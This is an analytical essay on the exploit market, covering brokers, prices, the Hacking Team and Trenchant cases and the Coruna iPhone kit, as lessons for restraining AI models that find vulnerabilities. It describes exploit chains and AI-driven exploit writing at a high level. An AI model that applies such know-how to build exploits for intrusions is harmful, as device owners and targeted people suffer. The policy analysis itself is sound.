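# Lessons from the exploit market for controlling AI that finds software vulnerabilities

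## How software flaws are found, sold and used

The exploit market is the trade in secret ways of breaking into phones, computers and networks. These methods rely on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Governments are the main customers, and many buy partly because they have too few specialists of their own, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes a billion-dollar international industry that has developed over about twenty years. Diplomats use the term "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" for the hacking tools and services on sale, including exploits, spyware and hackers for hire. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites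 a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities.

States have tried to restrain this trade with export licences, sanctions, lawsuits, purchasing bans and voluntary codes. AI models can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws, and governments and AI companies are placing similar restraints on the models. Whether a restraint works depends a good deal on the stage at which it applies, so this section follows one flaw from its discovery to its use against a victim.

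### From a coding mistake to an exploit chain

A phone might decode every picture it receives by text message before the owner opens the message. If the decoding code never checks the size stated in a picture file against the real size, a file with a false size can overwrite neighbouring memory. A freelance researcher who has spent months reading that code might notice the missing check.

As far as the researcher can tell, nobody else knows about the flaw. It is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix, usually because the maker does not know about it. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 secret vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016 and put their average life at 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

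A missing check is not worth much until the researcher knows whether the false picture can do anything more useful than crash the phone, whether it works every time, and whether it also works on last year's model. DeSombre Bernsen found that customers who fear discovery want more of this testing. Each extra week gives the maker another chance to fix the flaw first. Estimates of the labour vary widely. RAND found a median of 22 days from a known flaw to a working exploit, while DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that the job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. RAND's figure excludes the time spent finding the flaw, and exploitation has become harder since its data ended.

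Even a reliable exploit for the picture code would probably leave the attacker confined to the messaging app, because modern phones run each app in a sandbox, a walled-off area with few rights over the rest of the device. Getting out takes a second flaw, and reaching the kernel, the core of the operating system, may take a third. Attackers therefore use several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports several chains from 2025 that needed three or more vulnerabilities. Apple pays researchers at most $350,000 for a no-click network attack that stops in user space, where ordinary apps run, and up to $2 million for one that reaches the kernel.

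### Three outlets for a finder

The researcher can report the flaw to the phone's maker and collect a bug bounty, a reward for private reports. Under Apple's terms, only the first complete report earns money, and a finder who publishes before the fix gets nothing. With bonuses, Apple's top reward can exceed $5 million, but ordinary rewards are far smaller. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI agent that found 39 zero-days. Its developers reported them to Microsoft and received $203,000 in bounties, or about $5,200 a flaw. Makers also receive a great many worthless reports generated with AI. Apple may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit AI findings without validating them. Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public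 and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions.

Exploit brokers, firms that buy exploits from their finders and resell them, mostly to governments, may offer more. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro stress in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that buyers pay such sums for exclusive, working access, not just for a bug. One regular seller told Infosecurity Magazine in about 2018, for its article *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, that selling meant staying silent from then on and waiting up to six months for the money.

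A researcher with the right contacts could sell to a government directly, but most finders abroad have no such contacts, so brokers can charge a lot for an introduction. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that an ill-informed researcher might take $100,000 for a flaw that costs the eventual customer $750,000 to $1 million. Brokers also sell to other brokers, so the finder may never learn who the end user is (the party that uses the tool, which may not be the one that bought it). The customer cannot check whether a rival government has bought the same flaw.

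Criminals also trade flaws on their own forums. According to Infosecurity Magazine, people there often sell the same flaw several times, and some of the hacking kits on offer are fraudulent. Criminals' demand for flaws is also lower than the price of an iPhone flaw might suggest, since most thieves break in more cheaply with stolen passwords or old flaws that victims never patched. Charrier and colleagues linked only nine of the 90 zero-days they tracked in 2025 to groups seeking money.

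### Use, detection and repair

Suppose the researcher sells the picture flaw to a broker. The broker combines it with two other flaws and sells the chain to a spyware firm, which sells complete systems for secretly reading or tracking a target's device. The firm adds the program that copies messages and the servers that receive them, and it may guarantee to keep the system working for an agreed period. NSO Group's Pegasus is the best-known product of this kind. A police force that could never have built such a system can now use one to read a suspect's messages, and the picture flaw's value depends on how much those messages are worth to the police.

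Every use puts that investment at risk, because a crash record or a strange file on one phone may lead an investigator to the entire chain. This is probably one reason customers use the best chains sparingly. Apple describes spyware chains as costing millions of dollars to develop and being used against very few people. In 2025, for the first time in their series, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to spyware firms and their customers than to states' traditional espionage groups. Their figures cover only detected attacks, so a low count can mean that there were few attacks or that attackers avoided detection.

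An investigator who finds the picture flaw would usually report it privately to the software's maker, so that the maker can fix it before it is published. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the finder commonly allows 90 days. In practice, repair takes about that long or longer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and passes them to makers. Among the cases that were fixed, the median time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

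The flaw keeps some of its value after a patch is released, because owners still have to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues note that in companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Meanwhile, anyone who compares the new code with the old can see where the mistake was. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, has written browser exploits from public patches within hours. The spyware firm can therefore no longer reach a careful target whose phone updates overnight, but criminals have a cheap way into the phones of people who put updates off.

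### Shared knowledge and lasting copies

The researcher's notes on the picture flaw would have been much the same whoever received them. A software maker has to reproduce a flaw to fix it, and has to see what damage it allows to decide how urgent the fix is, so Apple asks people who report flaws for a working exploit or a reliable proof. *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn known flaws into attacks, describes this skill as useful both to attackers and to defenders, who can use it to rank which flaws matter most.

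Defenders and attackers need only some of the same things. Pesoli and colleagues treat a bug, a proof of its impact, an operational exploit chain and an accepted fix as separate goods with separate buyers. To fix a flaw, a phone maker needs one demonstration on a current phone. An intelligence service also wants stealth, near-perfect reliability and support for many models, and little of that extra work helps with the repair. Restricting only the extras would therefore hinder defenders little, while restricting the underlying knowledge is bound to hinder them too. But restricting only the extras is difficult, because the knowledge comes first and those who have it can then develop the extras in secret.

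Exploits also differ from most weapons in that a seller can keep the original and the buyer can make any number of copies. No contract or court order can prove that every copy has been deleted. EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency allegedly developed, leaked in 2017 and was used in the WannaCry ransomware. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* describes a later case in which Russian state hackers attacked Mongolian government websites with exploits that the spyware firms Intellexa and NSO Group had used earlier. Theft, resale or a shared supplier could explain the overlap. Patching the flaw on a device makes every copy of the exploit useless against that device, including copies that police bought lawfully.

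### What an AI model changes

An AI model can do the researcher's part of this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives a program's code on an isolated computer, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and revises it as often as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a proof that triggers it, and another run of the model judges whether the report is real and important. Many copies can work at once on different parts of a program. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this task; the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at patching flaws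 as well as exploiting them.

The time savings can be large. The security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a three-flaw chain against the Chrome browser in six days, and Google has fixed all three flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Cheap searching does not make the later steps equally cheap, though. Pesoli and colleagues write the cost of one confirmed flaw as

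$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

where $C_G$ is the cost of generating candidate reports, $C_V$ the cost of checking them, $N_c$ the number of candidates and $\pi_s$ the share that prove genuine. Take some invented figures: a thousand candidates cost $20 each to generate and $100 each to check, and one in ten is real. Each real flaw then costs $1,200. If generation became free the figure would fall only to $1,000, and the maker would still have to write, review and ship the fix. What happens to exploit prices is less clear. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, writing from a firm in the trade, called the future of the offensive market in the age of AI one of its most hotly debated topics.

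### Four points of control

A government or company can try to influence who finds flaws, who passes them to whom, what the holders do with them, or how quickly makers and owners fix them.

| Point of control | Example of a restraint | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Restricted access: offering an AI model only to vetted users instead of to the public | People outside the vetted group find fewer exploitable flaws, or find them later, while makers go on finding them |
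| Transfer | An export control: a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign country or person | Barred end users go without exploits, or pay more and wait longer, whichever seller they turn to |
| Use | A lawsuit or sanction against a spyware firm whose customers hack journalists | Fewer people suffer abusive intrusions, whichever tool the intruder uses |
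| Repair | Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties | Makers fix a larger share of reported flaws, and sooner, and owners install the fixes before attacks begin |

These measures cover a restraint's effects on the people it was meant to stop or protect, not just on the regulated firm. A spyware firm's bankruptcy achieves little if its engineers and customers have moved to a competitor. Refusing a licence also achieves little if the buyer got an equivalent exploit elsewhere.

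Repair is the easiest of the four to measure because it leaves dated public records. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that finders reported to them in bulk. The share was 58 to 94% for programmes that selected their reports carefully or worked inside the owner's process. The programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity of the flaws they report, so the way they report may not explain the whole gap. Attack times come from the US cyber agency CISA, which lists flaws once it has reliable evidence of an attack. For flaws listed within 90 days of their public record, the median time between the record and the listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. An owner who takes a month to install a fix is therefore late for many of the flaws that attackers use.

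Nobody can list the flaws that outsiders failed to find, so the best available evidence on discovery is how many months pass before people without access to a restricted model can do the same work by other means. Transfers happen in secret, and a broker's published price is an offer that may never lead to a sale. Court files and leaks provide some evidence of transfers, as does the occasional exploit found with someone who should not have it. Counts of spyware victims depend on how hard investigators look, so the number of known victims can rise in a year when abuse is falling.

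## Zero-day brokers and their attempts to police themselves

Most of what outsiders know about exploit contracts comes from one leak, the email archive of the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team, published in July 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the archive to examine the firm's dealings with exploit sellers. Many sellers dealt only with governments, so the firm relied on small suppliers and could not get the best iPhone exploits. The archive is therefore a better guide to the cheaper end of the market than to the top.

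### The terms of a sale

A sale through a broker often began with an emailed catalogue of exploits, many under code names, that listed the software each one attacked, the versions it worked on and sometimes a price. In March 2014, the American broker Netragard offered SPEEDSTORM 3 for $215,000. It attacked Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and games, on three versions of Windows, and included an escape from the sandbox. According to the entry, fuzzing (bombarding a program with random input until it crashes) should never reach the flaw. This would matter to a customer because someone else would probably soon find a flaw that fuzzing could reach.

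The description has to be detailed enough to sell the exploit, but not so detailed that a reader can find the flaw unaided. Tsyrklevich thought that a reader might reconstruct parts of one Netragard exploit chain from its entry, and that for small programs an auditor could tell where to look from the name alone. Sellers on criminal forums have the same problem. Dark Reading's *How the Shady Zero-Day Sales Game Is Evolving* describes middlemen there who ask for references and a piece of the code as proof, hold the full price in escrow, and describe the victims of a hack only in vague terms, such as "a Fortune 100 company".

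The customer eventually has to run the exploit, and by then the customer has a copy. Hacking Team had three days to test its first purchase from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. It offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he trusted the firm to test the exploit without him. Testing helps only if both sides have agreed on what counts as working. An Adobe Reader exploit that Hacking Team bought from Netragard for $80,500 failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1, but Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included that version. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000. In another deal, Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

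Customers pay extra for exclusivity, even though they cannot check it, because every additional user makes an exploit more likely to be discovered. The premium varied widely. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, so he earned more from four ordinary customers than from one exclusive customer. Tsyrklevich thought the steep discount for non-exclusive sales suggested that Toropov resold his exploits often, and noticed that a Flash exploit in Netragard's catalogue closely matched one that Toropov had described directly to Hacking Team. A rival broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for an exclusive Firefox exploit and $84,000 for a shared one, a discount of only 20%.

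Neither side knows how long a flaw will stay secret, and instalments divide that risk. For his first two sales Toropov received roughly half the price at the start and a quarter in each of the next two months, provided that Adobe had not patched the flaw. If the maker has a chance $p$ of patching the flaw in any month, an exploit with the price $P$ earns its seller on average

$$E = P\left[0.5 + 0.25(1-p) + 0.25(1-p)^2\right]$$

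If an exploit is priced at $100,000 and we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance of a patch each month, the seller would receive an average of $92,750. The seller also bears some risk from the customer's behavior, since careless use of the exploit makes a patch more likely.

Netragard's contract applied the same split to anything above $40,000. It also barred the customer from poaching Netragard's developers until a year after the contract ended, which protected the broker from being bypassed.

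Toropov wanted full payment up front, with a free replacement if the software's maker patched the flaw within two months. Hacking Team was wary of losing its warranty, so it kept to instalments for his third sale, a $39,000 Flash exploit, in April 2015. Adobe patched that flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied another exploit free of charge.

### From private catalogues to public price lists

Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, claims to have brokered exploits since 1999. For most of that time, prices circulated only among customers. Vupen, a French firm that developed and brokered exploits, sold subscriptions, and the US National Security Agency was a customer. Vupen closed in 2015, and its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, started Zerodium that July, telling Vice that researchers were frustrated by "the lack of decent rewards". In November Zerodium became the first broker to publish a full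 price list. Unlike the old catalogues, which were for customers, the list showed finders what they could earn.

Other brokers soon advertised for people who find vulnerabilities too. Fortune (2016) reported that Exodus Intelligence, a Texas firm, offered up to $500,000 less than a week after Apple announced its first bug bounty, which paid up to $200,000. Crowdfense opened in Dubai in 2018 with a budget of $10 million, which it had raised to $30 million by 2024. Operation Zero, founded in 2021, bought only for Russian customers.

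Most of the figures below come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits (2026)*, an online compilation. The exploits are roughly comparable because each gives remote control of a phone, but the older offers did not always require an attack that works without the victim clicking anything.

| Date | Exploit | Price | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | iPhone | $250,000 | Reported sale to a US government contractor |
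| By mid-2015 | iPhone, exclusive | Over $1 million | Desautels's private estimate to Hacking Team |
| November 2015 | iPhone | $500,000, briefly $1 million | Zerodium's offer |
| September 2016 | iPhone | $1.5 million | Zerodium's offer |
| January 2019 | iPhone, no click | $2 million | Zerodium's offer |
| 2019 | iPhone or Android, no click | Up to $3 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| September 2019 | Android, no click | $2.5 million | Zerodium's offer |
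| September 2023 | iPhone or Android, no click | Up to $20 million | Operation Zero's offer |
| 2024 to early 2026 | iPhone, no click | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense's offer |

Only the 2012 figure is a sale, and its source is a press report. The compilation also lists $900,000 that the FBI paid in 2016 for a way into an iPhone 5C, but the FBI already had physical possession of the phone. Even some "confirmed" sales are doubtful. Tsyrklevich found signs that Hacking Team never completed its purchase of one of them, a $95,000 Windows exploit from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International. Operation Zero's $20 million offer is probably the least informative number in the table. According to the compilation, the firm's founder lowered the offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, and the firm paid only $1.3 million for eight exploits stolen from a US defence contractor.

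The top advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 in 2015 to $7 million in 2024, or about 34% a year. The 2015 price looks too low as a starting point, though, because Desautels had already told Hacking Team that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million. Part of the early rise may therefore be public offers catching up with private prices. Desautels also thought such exploits were overpriced, and he had trouble getting them because their developers often had their own buyers.

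Of the brokers in the table, Crowdfense shows the clearest public signs of still being in business. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* took the $5 million to $7 million range from price lists public in early 2026, and ForkLog's *The zero-day market* found Crowdfense still offering up to $7 million that spring. In January 2025, Zerodium replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key. ForkLog attributes its decline to richer rivals and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of the exploits it bought. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, as SecurityWeek reported, but sanctions do not close a Russian company, and it may well still be buying exploits.

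New brokers also keep appearing. Intelligence Online's *Négoce de failles informatiques* (2026) reported in September that Turkish veterans of the trade had returned with a new firm offering several million dollars, more than any competitor so far. According to Trend Micro, regulatory changes have pushed most buying programmes in China out of public view.

### Netragard and the customer's customers

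Netragard claimed to sell only to buyers in the United States. Hacking Team was in Milan, so it bought through CICOM USA, an American company that acted as its proxy, with Netragard's knowledge and consent. Netragard and Hacking Team began working together in October 2013, about a year after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published its first report on the use of Hacking Team's software against activists in the United Arab Emirates. By March 2015 Desautels was dealing with Hacking Team directly, and he wrote, "We do understand who your customers are both afar and in the US."

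The leak four months later exposed Hacking Team's customer list, which included governments known for human rights violations. According to Threatpost, Netragard described its one sale to Hacking Team as an exception to its US-only policy. Desautels first ended the relationship and tightened vetting, then closed the whole brokering programme within weeks. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* explains that the firm "could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers", and adds that Hacking Team had sold to questionable parties without Netragard's knowledge. eWeek's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* also reported that the full list surprised Desautels.

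This is hard to reconcile with the March email. Desautels may have known about some of the customers but not the worst of them. But Netragard had relaxed its own rule before the leak, and nobody outside the two companies could have noticed.

Accounts also differ on whether he left for good. Desautels told Infosecurity Magazine in about 2018 that he had left the trade because he could not tell who he was really selling to, but Tsyrklevich writes that he later restarted the programme. He had closed it once before because, as Dark Reading's *Big Bucks Bug-Brokering Program Shuttered* reported, his customers were taking too long to close deals and pay.

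A more scrupulous broker would have done better than Netragard, but probably not much better. A broker can check who owns the company that signs the contract, where it operates, and what researchers have published about it. But after delivery, Hacking Team could build the exploit into its own system and supply it to governments whose names it kept confidential. Netragard could not see who was targeted or take the exploit back. The payment terms did not help it stop Hacking Team's customers from using the exploit, because Netragard was the one being paid. Hacking Team, as the buyer, could stop paying if the flaw stopped working early.

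A seller's one way to stop buyers from using an exploit is to report the flaw to the software's maker so the maker can patch it. But a broker that did this would lose its remaining instalments, and its other customers would have reason to buy elsewhere. Hacking Team's technical chief complained that Vupen "burned" flaws after a set period to move the market, which put Hacking Team's own operations at risk.

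Refusals by other sellers had some effect. Hacking Team was short of exploits, and in 2013 its chief executive said that it urgently needed new suppliers. The refusals partly succeeded as a restraint on transfer, since the buyer waited longer and got worse exploits, though some of the sellers may simply have preferred governments' larger budgets. Hacking Team responded by going around the brokers. At a conference in Singapore in 2014 it met a researcher, Eugene Ching, who founded a company and worked for Hacking Team for about $60,000 a year. He delivered a Windows exploit in April 2015 and received a bonus of about $20,000. His annual pay and bonus together were less than the $95,000 that Vulnerabilities Brokerage International had wanted for a similar exploit.

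Spyware customers could also turn to another vendor. In 2013, an Israeli reseller had a customer it could not sell NSO Group's software to because of NSO's political commitments, so it approached Hacking Team on the customer's behalf.

According to Tsyrklevich, writing that July, Hacking Team's other exploit suppliers stayed after Netragard left, and its sales were still increasing. Earlier reports of abuse had even brought in customers by making the firm better known. It later declined, and a new owner bought it in 2019 for one euro.

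### What rising prices show

Restraints on transfer should raise prices, so the fourteenfold rise in advertised prices for iPhone exploits may be a sign that they work, but prices would also rise if phones became harder to break or if more customers wanted to break them. If phones are harder to break, the credit belongs mainly to Apple's and Google's engineers. Growing demand would mean that the restraints are failing to keep buyers out and that higher rewards are drawing more researchers into the trade. The prices are evidence in favour of licences and sanctions only if sellers are charging for legal risk.

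Price differences between products favour the first explanation. Crowdfense advertises $5 million or more for an iPhone chain but only $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, even though one such exploit can let an attacker into hundreds of organisations. Firewall flaws may simply be cheaper because they are easier to find and exploit, though Trend Micro calls them underpriced for the access they give.

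Windows prices support the same conclusion. In 2013 and 2014, Hacking Team's suppliers asked between $90,000 and $150,000 for exploits that give an attacker greater rights on a Windows machine. Crowdfense now lists $100,000 for this type of exploit. Crowdfense's figure is what a finder receives, while the older figures are what a customer would pay, so the customer's price may have risen, but probably not fourteenfold. A general increase in legal risk should have raised Windows prices along with phone prices, unless the risk falls mainly on phone exploits because spyware firms want them most.

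Phones have not become steadily harder to break, however. MacRumors' *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020) reports that in May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying iPhone exploits for two to three months because it had received too many. Bekrar said that the iPhone's security was in bad shape. Zerodium normally offered up to $2 million for such exploits at the time, so an advertised price can stay high even when the broker has more exploits than it wants.

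Demand has grown as well. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, puts the spyware market at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits* reports that spyware firms and their customers took the lead in 2025, accounting for 15 of the roughly 43 exploited zero-days that Google could attribute, compared with 12 for state espionage groups.

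The number of exploits sold would help show whether demand or scarcity is raising prices. If restraints were making exploits scarce, brokers would sell fewer at higher prices, whereas growing demand would raise both prices and sales. Nobody publishes sales figures, and the substitutes are poor. Google counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which doesn't suggest a shrinking trade, although its researchers think spyware firms' greater secrecy probably hinders discovery, as Decipher's *Google* (2026) reports. Zerodium's reported spending rose from around $500,000 a month in 2015 to between $1 million and $3 million a month in 2019. Its top iPhone offer quadrupled over the same years, so it may have been buying about as many exploits as before and paying more for each.

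The timing counts against legal risk as the main cause, because Zerodium's offers made that fourfold jump before the US restricted NSO Group in 2021 and Intellexa in 2024. Legal risk may explain some of the later increases, and why a buyer that many researchers cannot lawfully supply has to offer more. Operation Zero's $20 million offer could have been such a premium, but nobody has shown that it ever paid that much. Phones that are harder to hack and richer customers together explain most of the evidence, so the price rises do little to show that controls on the trade are working. Prices from 2026 on will be even harder to interpret because AI is changing the cost of finding flaws.

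### Why regulation made so little headway

*Zero Progress on Zero-Days* (Fidler, 2024), a law review article, covers the decade after 2014, when a global market in ready-made spyware developed and governments could buy surveillance that had once required skilled tradecraft. Fidler calls attempts to control spyware and its components in that period "stark failures" and draws lessons from them for future rules. The lessons are that countries should build coalitions of willing states instead of strong-arming existing multilateral institutions into taking up the problem, and that export controls and sanctions should target specific bad actors, not particular technologies. Fidler also repeats an earlier call for governments to be open about their own use of spyware.

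The advice to target actors fits the Hacking Team deals, because the same Flash exploit could serve a police force with a warrant or a government hunting its critics. Netragard, a broker, reached a similar conclusion. It opposed rules aimed at zero-days themselves and asked for rules that hold end buyers accountable for how they use exploits, much as US law regulates guns. Netragard had an interest in this position, since it would leave brokers free to sell and place the burden on their customers.

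A government can only penalise a bad actor that it can identify. Panagiotopoulos, summarising a 2026 report by the Atlantic Council, writes that brokers and resellers have enabled sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. This can be simple to do. Even if Hacking Team had been on a sanctions list in 2013, a check of the name on the contract would have found CICOM USA, an American company.

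Coalitions have a related weakness, because most of the brokers are based outside their member countries. Crowdfense is in the United Arab Emirates, which Decipher mentions among the countries whose state-sponsored groups develop and use zero-days. Operation Zero is Russian, and the newest large broker is Turkish. Coalition members can punish their own citizens for selling to such firms and cut the firms off from their banks, but they have no control over the firms' licences.

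Tsyrklevich was more sceptical in 2015. He doubted that even the export rules then under discussion in Washington would keep such tools from repressive governments, because America had long supported repressive allies. He thought governments would do more to thwart Hacking Team by improving software security. The fate of Toropov's exploits supports this view. Two of his Flash flaws were still unknown to Adobe when the archive leaked, one of them 18 months after he had sold it. Adobe then patched both, so the exploits stopped working against updated computers for every customer, whichever broker had sold them.

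## The stolen Trenchant exploits and the Coruna iPhone kit

Netragard lost track of its exploits because its customer sold to other buyers. Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, mostly avoided that problem by selling only to the US government and a few close allies. Eight of its tools still reached a Russian broker because one of its managers stole them.

The manager, Peter Williams, is an Australian who had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. By 2016 he had joined one of the two firms that L3Harris merged into Trenchant in 2018, and in October 2024 he became Trenchant's general manager. The fullest account of the case is Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which the journalist Kim Zetter based largely on court filings.

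### Eight contracts with Operation Zero

In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and offered a Trenchant tool to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that later advertised $20 million for phone exploits. *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), the document that charged him, lists seven trade secrets that he stole between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth that he passed on between June and August 2025. It labels them Items 1 to 8, and prosecutors have never said publicly which phones or programs the tools attacked.

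Operation Zero agreed to pay about $240,000 for the first tool, $2 million for the second in December 2023, and $500,000 for the eighth in June 2025. The $2 million was in line with prices it had advertised in September 2023. It promised about $4 million across all eight contracts, so the other five tools averaged about $250,000 each. As in Hacking Team's deals, the buyer spread out its payments. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams received the first payment once Operation Zero confirmed that a tool worked, and was due more if it kept working. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

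Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. If that figure is right, Operation Zero did not pay him the full $2 million for the second tool.

The broker paid little for these tools. Williams told the FBI that the first and third alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. Even if his estimate was several times too high, $240,000 for one of them was a bargain. A thief can undercut honest suppliers because his employer has already paid for the research.

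Williams's reasons for taking the risk are less clear. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period. His lawyer and family described depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury.

### The internal inquiry

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. This protected the code from outside hackers, but Williams had "super user" rights and could see every tool on the network and the logs of what people did there. He copied tools onto a portable hard drive at the Washington and Sydney offices and moved them to a personal computer. He then removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant and sent the code to the buyer.

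In October 2024, thirty months after the first contract, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

In February 2025, Williams suspended a developer in a video call, and the company later fired the developer. He learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits.

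Williams kept selling while the FBI ran its own investigation. He sent the eighth tool to Operation Zero in June 2025, days before agents interviewed him on 2 July. In that interview he suggested that an insider had probably copied the code onto a phone or an external drive, as he had done himself. On 6 August agents showed him copies of his contracts and receipts for his payments, and he confessed.

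He also admitted selling at least one more tool to Operation Zero after recognising some of his earlier code in the hands of a South Korean broker. He may have learned of the resale by luck. The reported contract terms gave him no say over who received the tools next.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for. He also forfeited $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. Zero Day reported that in May the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in earlier restitution. Prosecutors had sought $35 million, which matched his estimate for the two tools.

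Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to any customer without government permission, and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm. The U.S. Department of Justice says the tools were meant only for the US government and select allies. Both could be true if the limit on customers was Trenchant's policy rather than a legal requirement. Outsiders cannot judge how much harm the sales did, because the court sealed the impact statements from the company and the intelligence agencies.

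L3Harris declined to comment when Williams pleaded guilty (Insurance Journal, 2025). Prosecutors have not accused L3Harris or Trenchant of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

### Sanctions on the buyer

On the day of the sentence, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against trade secret theft that the government had never used before, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Treasury used a separate order on malicious cyber activity. The sanctions freeze the targets' property in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them.

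According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the Treasury also sanctioned a second exploit broker, which operates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan, and a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has held American hospitals to ransom.

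MeriTalk reported that the Treasury also said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom the Treasury did not name. The government has therefore confirmed one resale but has not described the rest of the tools' route.

It is too early to tell whether the sanctions have reduced Operation Zero's purchases. They came almost four years after Williams's first contract, too late to stop Operation Zero from getting the eight tools. They may deter the next insider, who would now be breaking sanctions law as well as stealing. But Williams used a false name and an exchange that generally did not ask for customers' identities, and someone who takes those precautions probably does not expect to be caught.

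### Coruna's three known users

A week after the sentence, on 3 March, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), a report on a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that had spread much further than its makers can have intended. The exploits combine into five full chains, which together cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

The attack begins when someone opens a web page that contains the kit in a hidden frame. A script checks that the device is a real iPhone, identifies the model and iOS version, and loads the matching exploit for WebKit, the software that displays web pages. A second exploit gets around pointer authentication, a check that makes it harder for an attacker to redirect a running program. The kit then downloads further exploits to escape the browser's sandbox and take over the kernel, and installs a program that does whatever the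 operator wants. iVerify, a phone security company that had been tracking the kit independently, reports in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that the attack takes seconds and the owner sees nothing.

| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed spyware firm | A few chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
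| End of 2025 | A criminal group operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who visited its fake financial websites |

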